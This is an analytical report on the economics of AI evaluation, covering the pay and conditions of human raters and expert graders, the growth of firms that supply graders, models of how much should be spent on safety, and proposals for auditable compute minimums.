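California's SB 53 makes developers disclose the role of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Legislators dropped a proposal for compulsory independent audits before passing the law. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need a stronger evaluation system to make the law work.

In 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the accord in connection with their new arrangements. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that relying on companies' goodwill wasn't enough.

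Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, but its law appears to let the developer choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

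## What is happening to the people paid to evaluate AI?

Three groups of people are paid to evaluate AI. Outsourcing firms hire general raters to compare, grade and correct models' everyday answers. Other firms hire lawyers, doctors and physicists by the hour to write hard tasks and grade models' attempts at them. Developers, governments and organisations such as METR employ a much smaller group of specialists to design safety tests and interpret the results. Some large employers have cut general raters since 2025, while at least one firm that supplies experts has grown very quickly.

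Much of the first two groups' work becomes training data, so only part of their pay is evaluation spending. When a rater prefers one answer to another, the developer can use that preference to test whether its new model beats the old one, or to train the model to write more answers like the preferred one. The developer should avoid using the same question for both, because a question no longer tests a model fairly once the model has trained on it.

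Google and its raters describe the raters' work differently. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a Google spokesperson said that raters' feedback helps measure the company's systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". Ricardo Levario was one of the first 25 "super raters" at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that works on Google's AI products. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that he often rewrote the AI's responses and also drafted detailed instructions for training it.

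The difference affects how much of the raters' pay counts as evaluation spending. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on the Google contract in May 2025, and Futurism reports that they earned $16 to $21 an hour. If they all worked full time, their wages came to between $45 million and $59 million a year. All of that is evaluation spending if Google's description of the work is right, but a good part of it is not if Levario's is.

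### What raters earn

Hourly pay for general rating is more than ten times higher in the United States than in Kenya or Egypt, though the figures are rough. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* notes that there is little empirical data on what these workers earn, and most of it comes from people who chose to answer a questionnaire.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the campaign group TechEquity, covers 160 workers in the United States. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey that drew 57 responses from Kenyan workers during a wave of layoffs. Raymond (2026) surveyed about 700 people in Egypt. *GENDIS* (2026), an academic project on YouTube comments, published what it paid its nine annotators. It isn't a frontier developer, but its figures show what one institution pays educated people for careful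 labelling.

| Country | Reported pay | Rough hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $15 an hour (median) | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Kenya | about $200 a month | $1, at 45 hours a week | WageIndicator |
| Kenya | $10.47 to $13.92 a day | $1.30 to $1.75, at 8 hours a day | *GENDIS* |
| Nigeria | $8.60 a day | $1.10, at 8 hours a day | *GENDIS* |
| Egypt | $59 a month | $1.10, at 12.3 hours a week | Raymond |
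| India | $4.40 a day | $0.55, at 8 hours a day | *GENDIS* |

The Egyptian workers earn 40 per cent of the monthly minimum wage of $147, but they spend only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. Their hourly pay is higher than that of someone working 48 hours a week for the minimum wage, who would get about 70 cents an hour. Their main problem is a shortage of work, which is serious because three-quarters of them depend on the platforms to pay their bills.

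American raters also run short of work. In the union survey, two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30 per cent received any pay for that time. A typical worker was paid for 29 hours a week and earned $435. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would lower that worker's effective hourly pay from $15 to under $12.

Some platforms pay by the task. Rojas (2025), in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 cents a task. One of her employers failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after a change to its payroll software.

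Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. If that applies everywhere, a Kenyan labeller working on Claude earns about 16 times the typical rate in the table. The surveys don't match pay to the developer that ordered the work, so they can't be used to check Anthropic's statement.

Raters' working conditions also matter to anyone who relies on their verdicts. In the union survey, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. More than half of those with a time allowance felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The standard methods for correcting a model judge assume the human labels are right. If a model deserves to pass 72 per cent of its tasks and hurried raters give the wrong verdict on a random 10 per cent of them, the measured score will be about 68 per cent. Hiring more hurried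 raters won't move it closer to 72.

### Contracts and layoffs

Most raters can lose their work at short notice. GlobalLogic classed Levario as temporary for his first year, without paid time off or holiday pay. Raters who came through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues because the agencies kept a share. Only 23 per cent of the workers in the union survey had health insurance from their employer. In Kenya, the outsourcing firm CloudFactory has begun to offer three- and six-month contracts on new projects, which WageIndicator counts as progress.

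More than 1,000 workers in Kenya lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi firm that did content moderation and AI training. Some now plan to move to other platforms or leave Nairobi. The Data Labelers Association, which represents workers like them, grew from about 800 members in October 2025 to 1,100 by June 2026.

The cuts at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are easier to follow than those at its rivals because it employs many of its own raters, whom it calls tutors. Its rivals mostly use contractors from other firms, so their cutbacks may appear only as fewer tasks for those contractors. On 12 September 2025 xAI told at least 500 people they were losing their jobs. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* reports that membership of the annotators' chat channel fell from 1,500 to just over 1,000. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI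 tutors working on Grok* adds that the company promised to pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November.

xAI explained in its email to staff that it was hiring more specialist tutors and no longer needed most of the generalists. In public, it said it would increase its team of specialists tenfold.

At first xAI's hiring matched the plan. By March 2026 it was recruiting portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). But it also laid off more staff that month, and on 3 June Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company had stopped recruiting specialists. Sources quoted in Bhowmik's *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026) blamed an overwhelmed human resources department and did not expect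 the pause to last.

A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described the team as including "hundreds of experts". If that means fewer than a thousand, the team could have grown tenfold only if it started with fewer than a hundred specialists.

### The dispute at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic expanded fast in 2023, at one point hiring up to 20 raters a week for Google's AI products, and had about 1,800 by the start of 2025. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while super raters, who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work.

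In January 2025 Levario and other union members circulated a survey about pay and conditions on the company's internal channels. GlobalLogic restricted the use of those channels two weeks later and then fired Levario. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union took the case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. Google replied that the raters work for GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions.

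Hundreds of GlobalLogic's raters lost their jobs in the first months of 2025, leaving about 1,400 by May. The company dismissed almost 250 more in September. If it hired nobody in between, its rater workforce had shrunk by more than a third since January.

The firm attributed the September cuts to a "ramp down" of the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. Many of the workers believed they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay. Automation may also have played a part, since Google was reportedly developing a model to rate AI responses, though it wasn't clear whether the model was ready to take over. All three explanations could be partly true, because a company that expects to need fewer raters soon has less reason to settle a dispute with the ones it has.

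Another case over who employs Google's contract staff has since gone further. In April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of some writers and analysts who work for Accenture, and must bargain with their union. Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026) reports that both sides then went to appeals courts. The ruling doesn't cover the GlobalLogic raters, but if it survives, Google will find it harder to argue that an outsourcing firm alone is responsible for the people who grade its models.

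### Experts by the hour

The market for expert graders looks very different. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment business, now supplies professionals to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Information*, says that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that build AI models. In November Mercor raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier.

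Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, counts more than five million experts in its network. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) describes them as "getting paid to train frontier AI models", but most of them must have had little or no paid work. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year, or $82 each if shared among five million people. At $90 an hour, it would pay for about 4.5 million hours, equivalent to some 4,500 people working full time for six months.

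That $410 million is the most Mercor's contractors could have earned from evaluation, since the firm also sells training data. Even that maximum is under 5 per cent of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the same six months.

Pay varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tracker run by the job board AITraining.jobs, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. The table gives the highest and lowest median rates among the platforms the tracker compares.

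| Kind of work | Highest median rate | Lowest median rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Red-teaming and AI safety, roles open to US residents | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) |

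(Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails.)

Pay varies partly because the platforms recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform advertises 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one in a typical kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, which the tracker groups together, Surge AI's median is $300 and Volga Partners' is $24. The two platforms may want different people, perhaps senior lawyers and law students respectively, but the tracker's categories are too broad to tell.

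Individual advertisements offer even higher pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. A year earlier, Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, listed expert work at $30 to $50 an hour.

Advertised rates are a poor guide to income because they don't show how many hours a person gets. A lawyer who gets five hours a week at $180 an hour makes about $47,000 a year, while one who gets a single 20-hour project makes $3,600. An advertisement can also stay up long after the platform has enough applicants.

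Expert grading costs developers more than the graders receive. If Mercor keeps a third of its revenue, a developer pays $135 for an hour of grading that earns the expert $90. At that price, $20 buys less than nine minutes of an expert's time, including reading the answer, which is enough for a short question but not for a long legal memo.

### Disputes over status and pay

Raters and experts usually work as freelancers, so they lack most of the protections that employees have. Workers in the United States have filed several cases against Scale AI. Some accuse it of failing to pay them or of wrongly treating them as contractors. Others say it exposed them to traumatic material without adequate safeguards. Their examples include having to talk to a chatbot about how to poison someone or commit suicide, which is the kind of conversation that safety testing needs.

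Scale declined to discuss the court cases with Rojas. It said it warns workers before sensitive tasks, lets them stop at any time and pays at least the local minimum wage. Labellers in Kenya accuse its subsidiary Remotasks of cutting off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. The company replied that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed work. Surge AI, which works with Anthropic, also faces legal action in the United States.

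If courts decided that these workers were employees, human labels would probably cost more. American employers, for example, would owe payroll taxes and have to pay for at least some of the waiting time. Based on the union survey's figures, paying a typical rater for eight hours of waiting as well as 29 hours of work would raise the wage cost of each finished task by 28 per cent.

Mercor also depends on its customers' trust. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Developers tell these firms which abilities they are testing and what a good answer looks like. A leak could expose a developer's plans and its test questions, and a benchmark that took experts months to build could quickly lose most of its value.

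### The specialists who design safety tests

Surveys of raters leave out the salaried specialists who decide what to test for and how. The market for their work is much smaller than the market for raters. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, while Mercor's contractors earned that much about every four days in the first half of 2026.

Job advertisements are probably the best way to follow demand for these specialists. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, listed in its *Leading AI companies*. California requires most employers to advertise a pay range, so such an archive can show what a developer offers for evaluation work and how many posts it is trying to fill.

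Evaluation jobs are hard to count from advertisements. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a developer may leave it open all year in case somebody exceptional applies. A post that stays open for six months could mean strong demand, a shortage of candidates or poor pay. Job titles are also unreliable, because a search for "evaluation" would miss a security engineer who builds sandboxes for dangerous tests and include somebody who measures whether customers like a chatbot's tone.

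Hourly rates give a partial idea of what evaluators can earn. Across all platforms, the median advertised rate for red-teaming and AI safety work open to US residents is $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science. Someone who could find 2,000 hours of this work a year would make $180,000. Anyone with the skills to design such tests could presumably ask a developer for at least that much as a steady salary, probably with shares as well. Nonprofits and governments have to compete with the whole package, and shares in a company valued in the trillions are hard to match.

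Expert contractors can relieve only part of the shortage. A biologist hired for 20 hours can write questions about growing viruses, but somebody still has to decide whether those questions reveal a real danger and what score should worry the developer. Models can't yet make these decisions reliably either. GPT-6 Astra, for example, misread its own pilot experiment for Epoch AI.

### What it takes to compare models with people

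Some of the most useful evidence about AI requires people to do the same tasks. METR's 71 expert attempts at the seven RE-Bench tasks lasted eight hours each, or 568 hours in total. At $90 an hour, probably too low for experienced machine-learning engineers, their labor would cost about $51,000, excluding recruitment, supervision and the chips the experts used.

A model needs about ten passes to match the people's 71 attempts, and each pass costs $140 to $840 in chip time. The people therefore cost 6 to 36 times as much as the chips for the same number of attempts. The human results stay useful longer, though, because METR can compare every later model with them until models are too good for the comparison to be interesting.

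An uplift trial is harder to reuse, because it measures how much a particular model helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

Even a trial of that size can miss a fairly large effect. If it had two equal groups and about half the people in each succeeded at a task, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 16 percentage points. A model that raised the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent would usually go unnoticed. Halving the margin would take about 600 people. (When success is rare the margin is narrower in percentage points, but then even a doubling of the success rate is a small difference.)

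As a hypothetical example, if 153 people each spent 100 hours in the laboratory at $20 an hour, their wages would total $306,000, and wages for 600 people would total $1.2 million. Laboratory space, materials and trained supervisors could easily cost more than the wages. A frontier developer could readily afford all of this, but the delay is a bigger obstacle. The results for the mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026, when developers were already selling newer ones.

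### Are machines replacing the raters?

A good model judge can replace nearly half of the human labels a tester needs, but making that judge cheaper replaces few more. Raters should therefore lose a lot of work when a good judge first becomes available and much less as its price falls.

The timing of the cuts at GlobalLogic fits this pattern, but the evidence that automation caused them is anecdotal. It consists mainly of a report that Google was building an automatic rater and some workers' fear that they were training their own replacements. In the union survey, 36 per cent of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52 per cent believed it would replace somebody else's. Their view deserves some weight because they know their tasks well, but they don't have access to their client's plans. xAI said it made its cuts because it wanted a different kind of human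 labour. In Kenya, workers lost their jobs when a customer left, and work that leaves one country may go to another.

Mercor's finances are more informative, because its business depends on how much human labour its customers want. The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030. Its direct costs, which are mostly contractors' pay, would fall from 67 cents of each dollar of revenue to 44 cents. Total pay would still grow if revenue rose by more than about half over the same period. Mercor expects revenue to grow much faster than that. It told investors that its annualised revenue would rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by December.

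Mercor showed these forecasts to investors while raising money, and its margin could rise for reasons other than automation. It also expects to sell more to ordinary businesses, which may pay higher prices than frontier developers do. Still, the forecasts describe a plausible outcome in which each dollar of evaluation and training work employs fewer people but the total keeps rising.

Automation is already changing how Mercor's own staff work. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Salaries don't include contractors' pay, which is far larger, so this doesn't show that models have taken over the grading.

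### Is demand moving from general to expert work?

xAI's email is the clearest statement that a developer wanted fewer generalists and more specialists, and Mercor's revenue shows that developers are buying a great deal of expert labour. As models get better at everyday questions, a general rater finds fewer mistakes in their answers. It takes a tax lawyer to notice that a confident paragraph about trusts is wrong.

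The September cuts at GlobalLogic are compatible with a falling demand for general work, whoever does it, even though the super raters had advanced degrees. They did much the same work as the generalists for a few dollars more, and a doctorate in history is of little use for grading recipes or travel plans. The pause at xAI is harder to interpret. A company with too many applicants and too few recruiters may need as many experts as before, but it can't have needed them very urgently.

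The patchy evidence on pay doesn't show a fall in raters' wages, which one might expect if demand had moved strongly away from general work. Michigan Public's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023) reports that pay for raters at Appen, another of Google's contractors, rose from about $10–13 an hour to at least $14 in January 2023, after a campaign by the union. GlobalLogic was paying at least $16 two years later. But these are different firms, and minimum standards and organised pressure can hold wages up while the number of jobs falls.

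Spending can move towards experts while total employment shrinks. A thousand full-time raters at $16 an hour cost $32 million a year. The same money pays for about 180 full-time experts at $90. If the developer doubled its budget and spent all of it on experts, it would employ about 360 people instead of a thousand, and the firm supplying them would report rapid growth. Mercor's revenue therefore can't show whether there is other work for the people who lost rating jobs. Most of them couldn't move into the expert market, because they would first have to enter one of the professions it hires from.

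Future demand for experts depends on how often developers need new tasks. Mercor calculates in *A benchmark map of the US economy* that public benchmarks cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs, and that just 12 of 89 healthcare occupations have reasonable coverage. Mercor sells the work that would fill these gaps, so it has an interest in making them look large.

Writing tests for the uncovered tasks might not take long. Suppose every uncovered task needed five test questions, and each question took an expert ten hours at $135 an hour. The total cost would be about $120 million, less than Mercor's revenue for June 2026. Many of the tasks are physical and wouldn't need this kind of test. To keep growing, Mercor needs customers who replace their tests as models master them, or who buy training data, which uses far more tasks than testing does.

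Mercor is also buying businesses that could reduce the need for repeated human grading. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years building copies of hundreds of workplace applications for AI agents to practise in. An accountant can help design a task in one of these environments and specify what the finished books should look like, and software can then check thousands of attempts. The accountant is paid only for the design. Software can't check some qualities, such as whether advice to a grieving client is kind as well as correct, so somebody would still need to read each of those answers, or at least a sample of them.

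## How large should the share be, and could a minimum be enforced?

A developer should keep spending on tests until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. A test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result, so its value depends on how likely it is to change a decision. Suppose a $10 million test has a 2 per cent chance of finding a fault that the developer then fixes, avoiding $1 billion of harm. That test is worth $20 million. A second $10 million test that mostly finds the same faults might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to another such fix, so it would be worth $5 million, which is less than its price.

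This rule gives an amount of money rather than a share. If a developer doubles its spending on chips but its models get no more dangerous, the right amount to spend on testing stays the same, so the right share halves.

### When other people bear the harm

A private developer stops too early if most of the harm falls on others. Suppose a model would cause $10 billion of expected harm a year with no testing, and every $100 million of testing halves the harm that remains. A developer that bears a fraction b of the harm minimises its own costs by spending:

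spending = $100 million × log₂(69.3 × b)

(The 69.3 is $10 billion divided by $100 million, times the natural logarithm of 2.)

| Developer's share of the harm (b) | Spending on tests | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $611m | $144m |
| 50% | $511m | $289m |
| 25% | $411m | $577m |
| 10% | $279m | $1,443m |
| 1% | nothing | $10,000m |

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm spends a little under half the right amount on evaluation, but this leaves ten times as much expected harm as spending the right amount would.

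Liability narrows the gap by making the developer compensate its victims, but it can't close the gap completely, partly because nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Even when victims can sue, they recover at most a fifth of their losses if a model causes $500 billion of damage and its developer is worth $100 billion. If they can prove their case only half the time, b falls to 10 per cent.

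Reputation helps when customers can see which companies are careful and have a careful one to choose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, so customers could not choose a company with a B or better. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. Competition is one likely reason. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Reputation can also misdirect spending, because outsiders can count tests more easily than they can judge them.

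### What a whole society should spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the same test to a whole society facing possible extinction. People in his model choose between consuming now and paying to reduce a one-off risk that arrives at the end of a period, ten years in the main case. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

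s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 years of average consumption. With a 1 per cent risk and an η of 0.01, society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

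Jones' full calculation gives 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The result is much higher than the rough calculation's 1.8 per cent mainly because the full calculation assumes spending is more effective. At the optimal level of spending, η is 0.275, more than 27 times its value in the rough calculation, but nobody has measured η for AI safety.

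Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent, and it was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, the best share falls to zero if the assumed risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

These figures exclude the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

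Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid doom, even if its probability is around 1 per cent. It compares this with an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and calls the underinvestment "colossal". The comparison is weak because the 10 per cent is the value of removing the risk entirely, which no budget can guarantee doing, and because a share of publications isn't a share of spending.

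None of these results can serve as a target for a developer's budget. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 16 times Anthropic's annualized total computing spending in the first half of 2026. The money in Jones' model could also pay for anything else that reduces the risk, such as preparing for pandemics. His results support spending more across society, but they don't show that testing models is the best use of that money. Jones thinks developers' choices affect other people so much that the market outcome is almost certainly inefficient, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

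### Who should give up the computing?

Gan asks whether a developer that wants to use more of its existing chips for safety research should take them from customers or from capability research. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the model's full-speed scenario, half of the computing goes to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety, and the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75 per cent.

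In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A regulator looks for the safest allocation that reduces customers' services by no more than 11.5 per cent during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

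| Allocation | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up computing, fixed shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers give up computing, mostly early | 50% | over a third at first, later 5% | the rest | 51% |
| Capability research gives up computing, fixed shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

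The fall from 75 to 51 per cent depends on assumed inputs. The 75 per cent is an illustrative figure from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 per cent, another figure from that example. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. The main version also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a version where it continues, a fixed allocation with the same limit on lost services leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent.

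The best source of computing for safety work depends on what happens to the research chips after the takeoff. If customers can use them all immediately, slowing research does a lot of harm by delaying that benefit, so the computing should come from customer service instead. If customers can't use them, some should come from capability research too. Capability research should also contribute if the regulator wants a much bigger safety effort, because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last.

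Capability research is also the cheaper source of chips if it uses more than about 64 per cent of computing, however much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the chips should come from capability research. But the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for research alone could be below 64 per cent.

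Gan's case for spending early applies better to safety methods than to tests. Developers can reuse a better way of detecting deception on every later model, but they can't test a model before they have trained it. Even for methods, the AI Futures Project sees an advantage in waiting, because smarter AIs could help with the research. In Gan's model, the case for early spending could reverse only if those AIs made safety research more than three times as productive over the takeoff.

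### Proposed minimums

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the largest minimum. According to Gan, they called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers spend at least 25 per cent of their compute on published safety research, or donate that compute to safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities.

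Neither proposal has a separate figure for evaluation. The table applies them to Anthropic's reported spending in the first half of 2026 and assumes that a third of the money goes to evaluation.

| Minimum | Applied to | Total | Evaluation, if a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (Bengio and colleagues) | R&D spending of $9.74bn | $3.2bn | $1.1bn |
| 25% (AI Futures Project) | compute spending of $8.945bn | $2.2bn | $750m |
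| 5% (AI Futures Project, at first) | compute spending of $8.945bn | $450m | $150m |

Anthropic's safety computing in that half-year probably cost about $320 million, or up to $390 million if all computing not used to serve paying customers counts as development. Meeting the starting minimum would require a modest increase, while meeting the full 25 per cent would require six or seven times what it spent.

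Evaluation could make up much more or much less than a third of each minimum. The phrase "safety and ethical use" is broad enough to include most tests of how a model behaves. The AI Futures Project's rule would exclude a lot of testing unless auditors allowed exceptions, because it would normally require developers to publish the code and results. Publishing test questions lets later models train on them, and some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. Monitoring would have a similar problem, since developers can't publish their customers' conversations.

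Donations could greatly expand outside evaluation. The 5 per cent minimum at Anthropic would be worth more than 50 times what METR spent in 2024. However, evaluators who accepted the money would depend on developers for it.

Larsen and Dean would instead cap capability research at 15 per cent of compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their illustration of a somewhat looser limit, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, while the shares for safeguard classifiers and non-capability research each rise from 4 to 11 per cent. A cap doesn't guarantee any of that extra safety work, because a developer could use all the freed compute to serve customers.

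### Comparisons with other industries

Another argument for 25 per cent draws on nuclear power. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) cites industry documents for the claim that nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 per cent of their capital costs on safety, and takes the midpoint. It would apply that share to AI once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

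The 205 appears to come from comparing the costs of disasters. The post puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion. It assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. Another 36 points would then multiply the danger by about 150, enough for an AI attack to do as much damage as Chernobyl. The post calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate.

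A nuclear plant's safety share also differs from an evaluation share because it is a share of construction costs, and much of it pays for physical protection such as containment structures and backup cooling. The closest AI equivalents are secure sandboxes and safety classifiers, which are mostly safeguards rather than tests. A plant may run for decades with the same basic design, while a developer has to test a new model every few months.

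Drug trials are more like evaluations because they test the product itself. However, companies must by law run them before selling a new medicine, and they are expensive partly because researchers must recruit patients and wait for results. An AI developer can run thousands of automated tests overnight, so it could test thoroughly and still spend a much smaller share than a drug company.

Chip designers check their designs heavily because they bear much of the cost of missing a serious mistake, which may force them to manufacture the chip again. Their spending shows how much testing a company buys to protect itself. That amount may be far too little for a product that mainly endangers other people.

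Aviation regulators limit risk instead of setting a spending share. The AI Futures Project cites the American limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. For AI companies, it gives the example of a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month, which is about 14,000 times the aviation limit per hour, for a far worse outcome. It calls this risk enormously high, but thinks companies might struggle to stay within even that limit if AI were improving very fast.

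### Auditing a share

To enforce a minimum share, an auditor needs a record of what the developer used its chips for, and developers don't yet keep suitable records. Gan reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company's estimate that safety took 6 per cent of development compute relied on best-effort labels.

Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job. Each entry would record who ran the job, when, on which chips and for how long. For research jobs, it would also list the code and data. For jobs that ran a finished model, it would record which model and whether its output fed into training. For monitoring jobs, it would identify the work they monitored.

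The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work in an hour. For example, 1,000 hours on a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 would count as 2,000 H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and an outside auditor would check the totals. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used.

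If all 30 projects in the sample were genuine, outsiders could be 95 per cent confident that companies had mislabelled less than about 10 per cent of the reported non-capability computing. This assumes that each description is detailed enough to show what the project was really for. The auditor also needs a complete list of the company's chips, because a log can't show what unlisted chips were doing.

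Larsen and Dean don't think their basic system is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to mislead the auditor. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the auditor couldn't distinguish a 5 per cent safety share from no safety work, but could confirm that a company reporting 25 per cent was using at least 19 per cent for safety.

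They also want false reports to have consequences. Companies would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or other filings that carry serious legal liability. That could make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully.

Evaluation should be easier to identify than safety research in a log like Larsen and Dean's, because a test runs a known set of tasks and produces scores. The log would need one more label to mark evaluation separately. An auditor could exclude runs whose output the company also used for training. Measuring the full evaluation share would also require auditing what the company spends on people.

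### Separating safety from capability work

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because most research is a mixture of the two and companies know much more about their own projects than regulators do.

Westover and Sheffield want a definition that most experts would apply in the same way and that would still slow AI progress after companies had adapted to it. Calling everything an AI company does "capability work" would meet both conditions, but then companies couldn't use their remaining compute to improve safety. Their definition is narrower, and they don't worry much about how to classify work that uses little compute. This is sensible for a cap, but it doesn't account for tests that are expensive mainly because experts spent months designing them.

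If a minimum for safety work counted doubtful cases as capability work, it would discourage projects that help with both, including some of the tests that developers have the strongest commercial reasons to do well.

The AI Futures Project's publication rule makes it mostly unnecessary to classify projects. If a company used its safety computing for capability research, it would pay the full cost but have to share the results with every competitor. But companies might keep their best code and newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. Auditors could let companies withhold some details, but would make sure they published any advances in capability.

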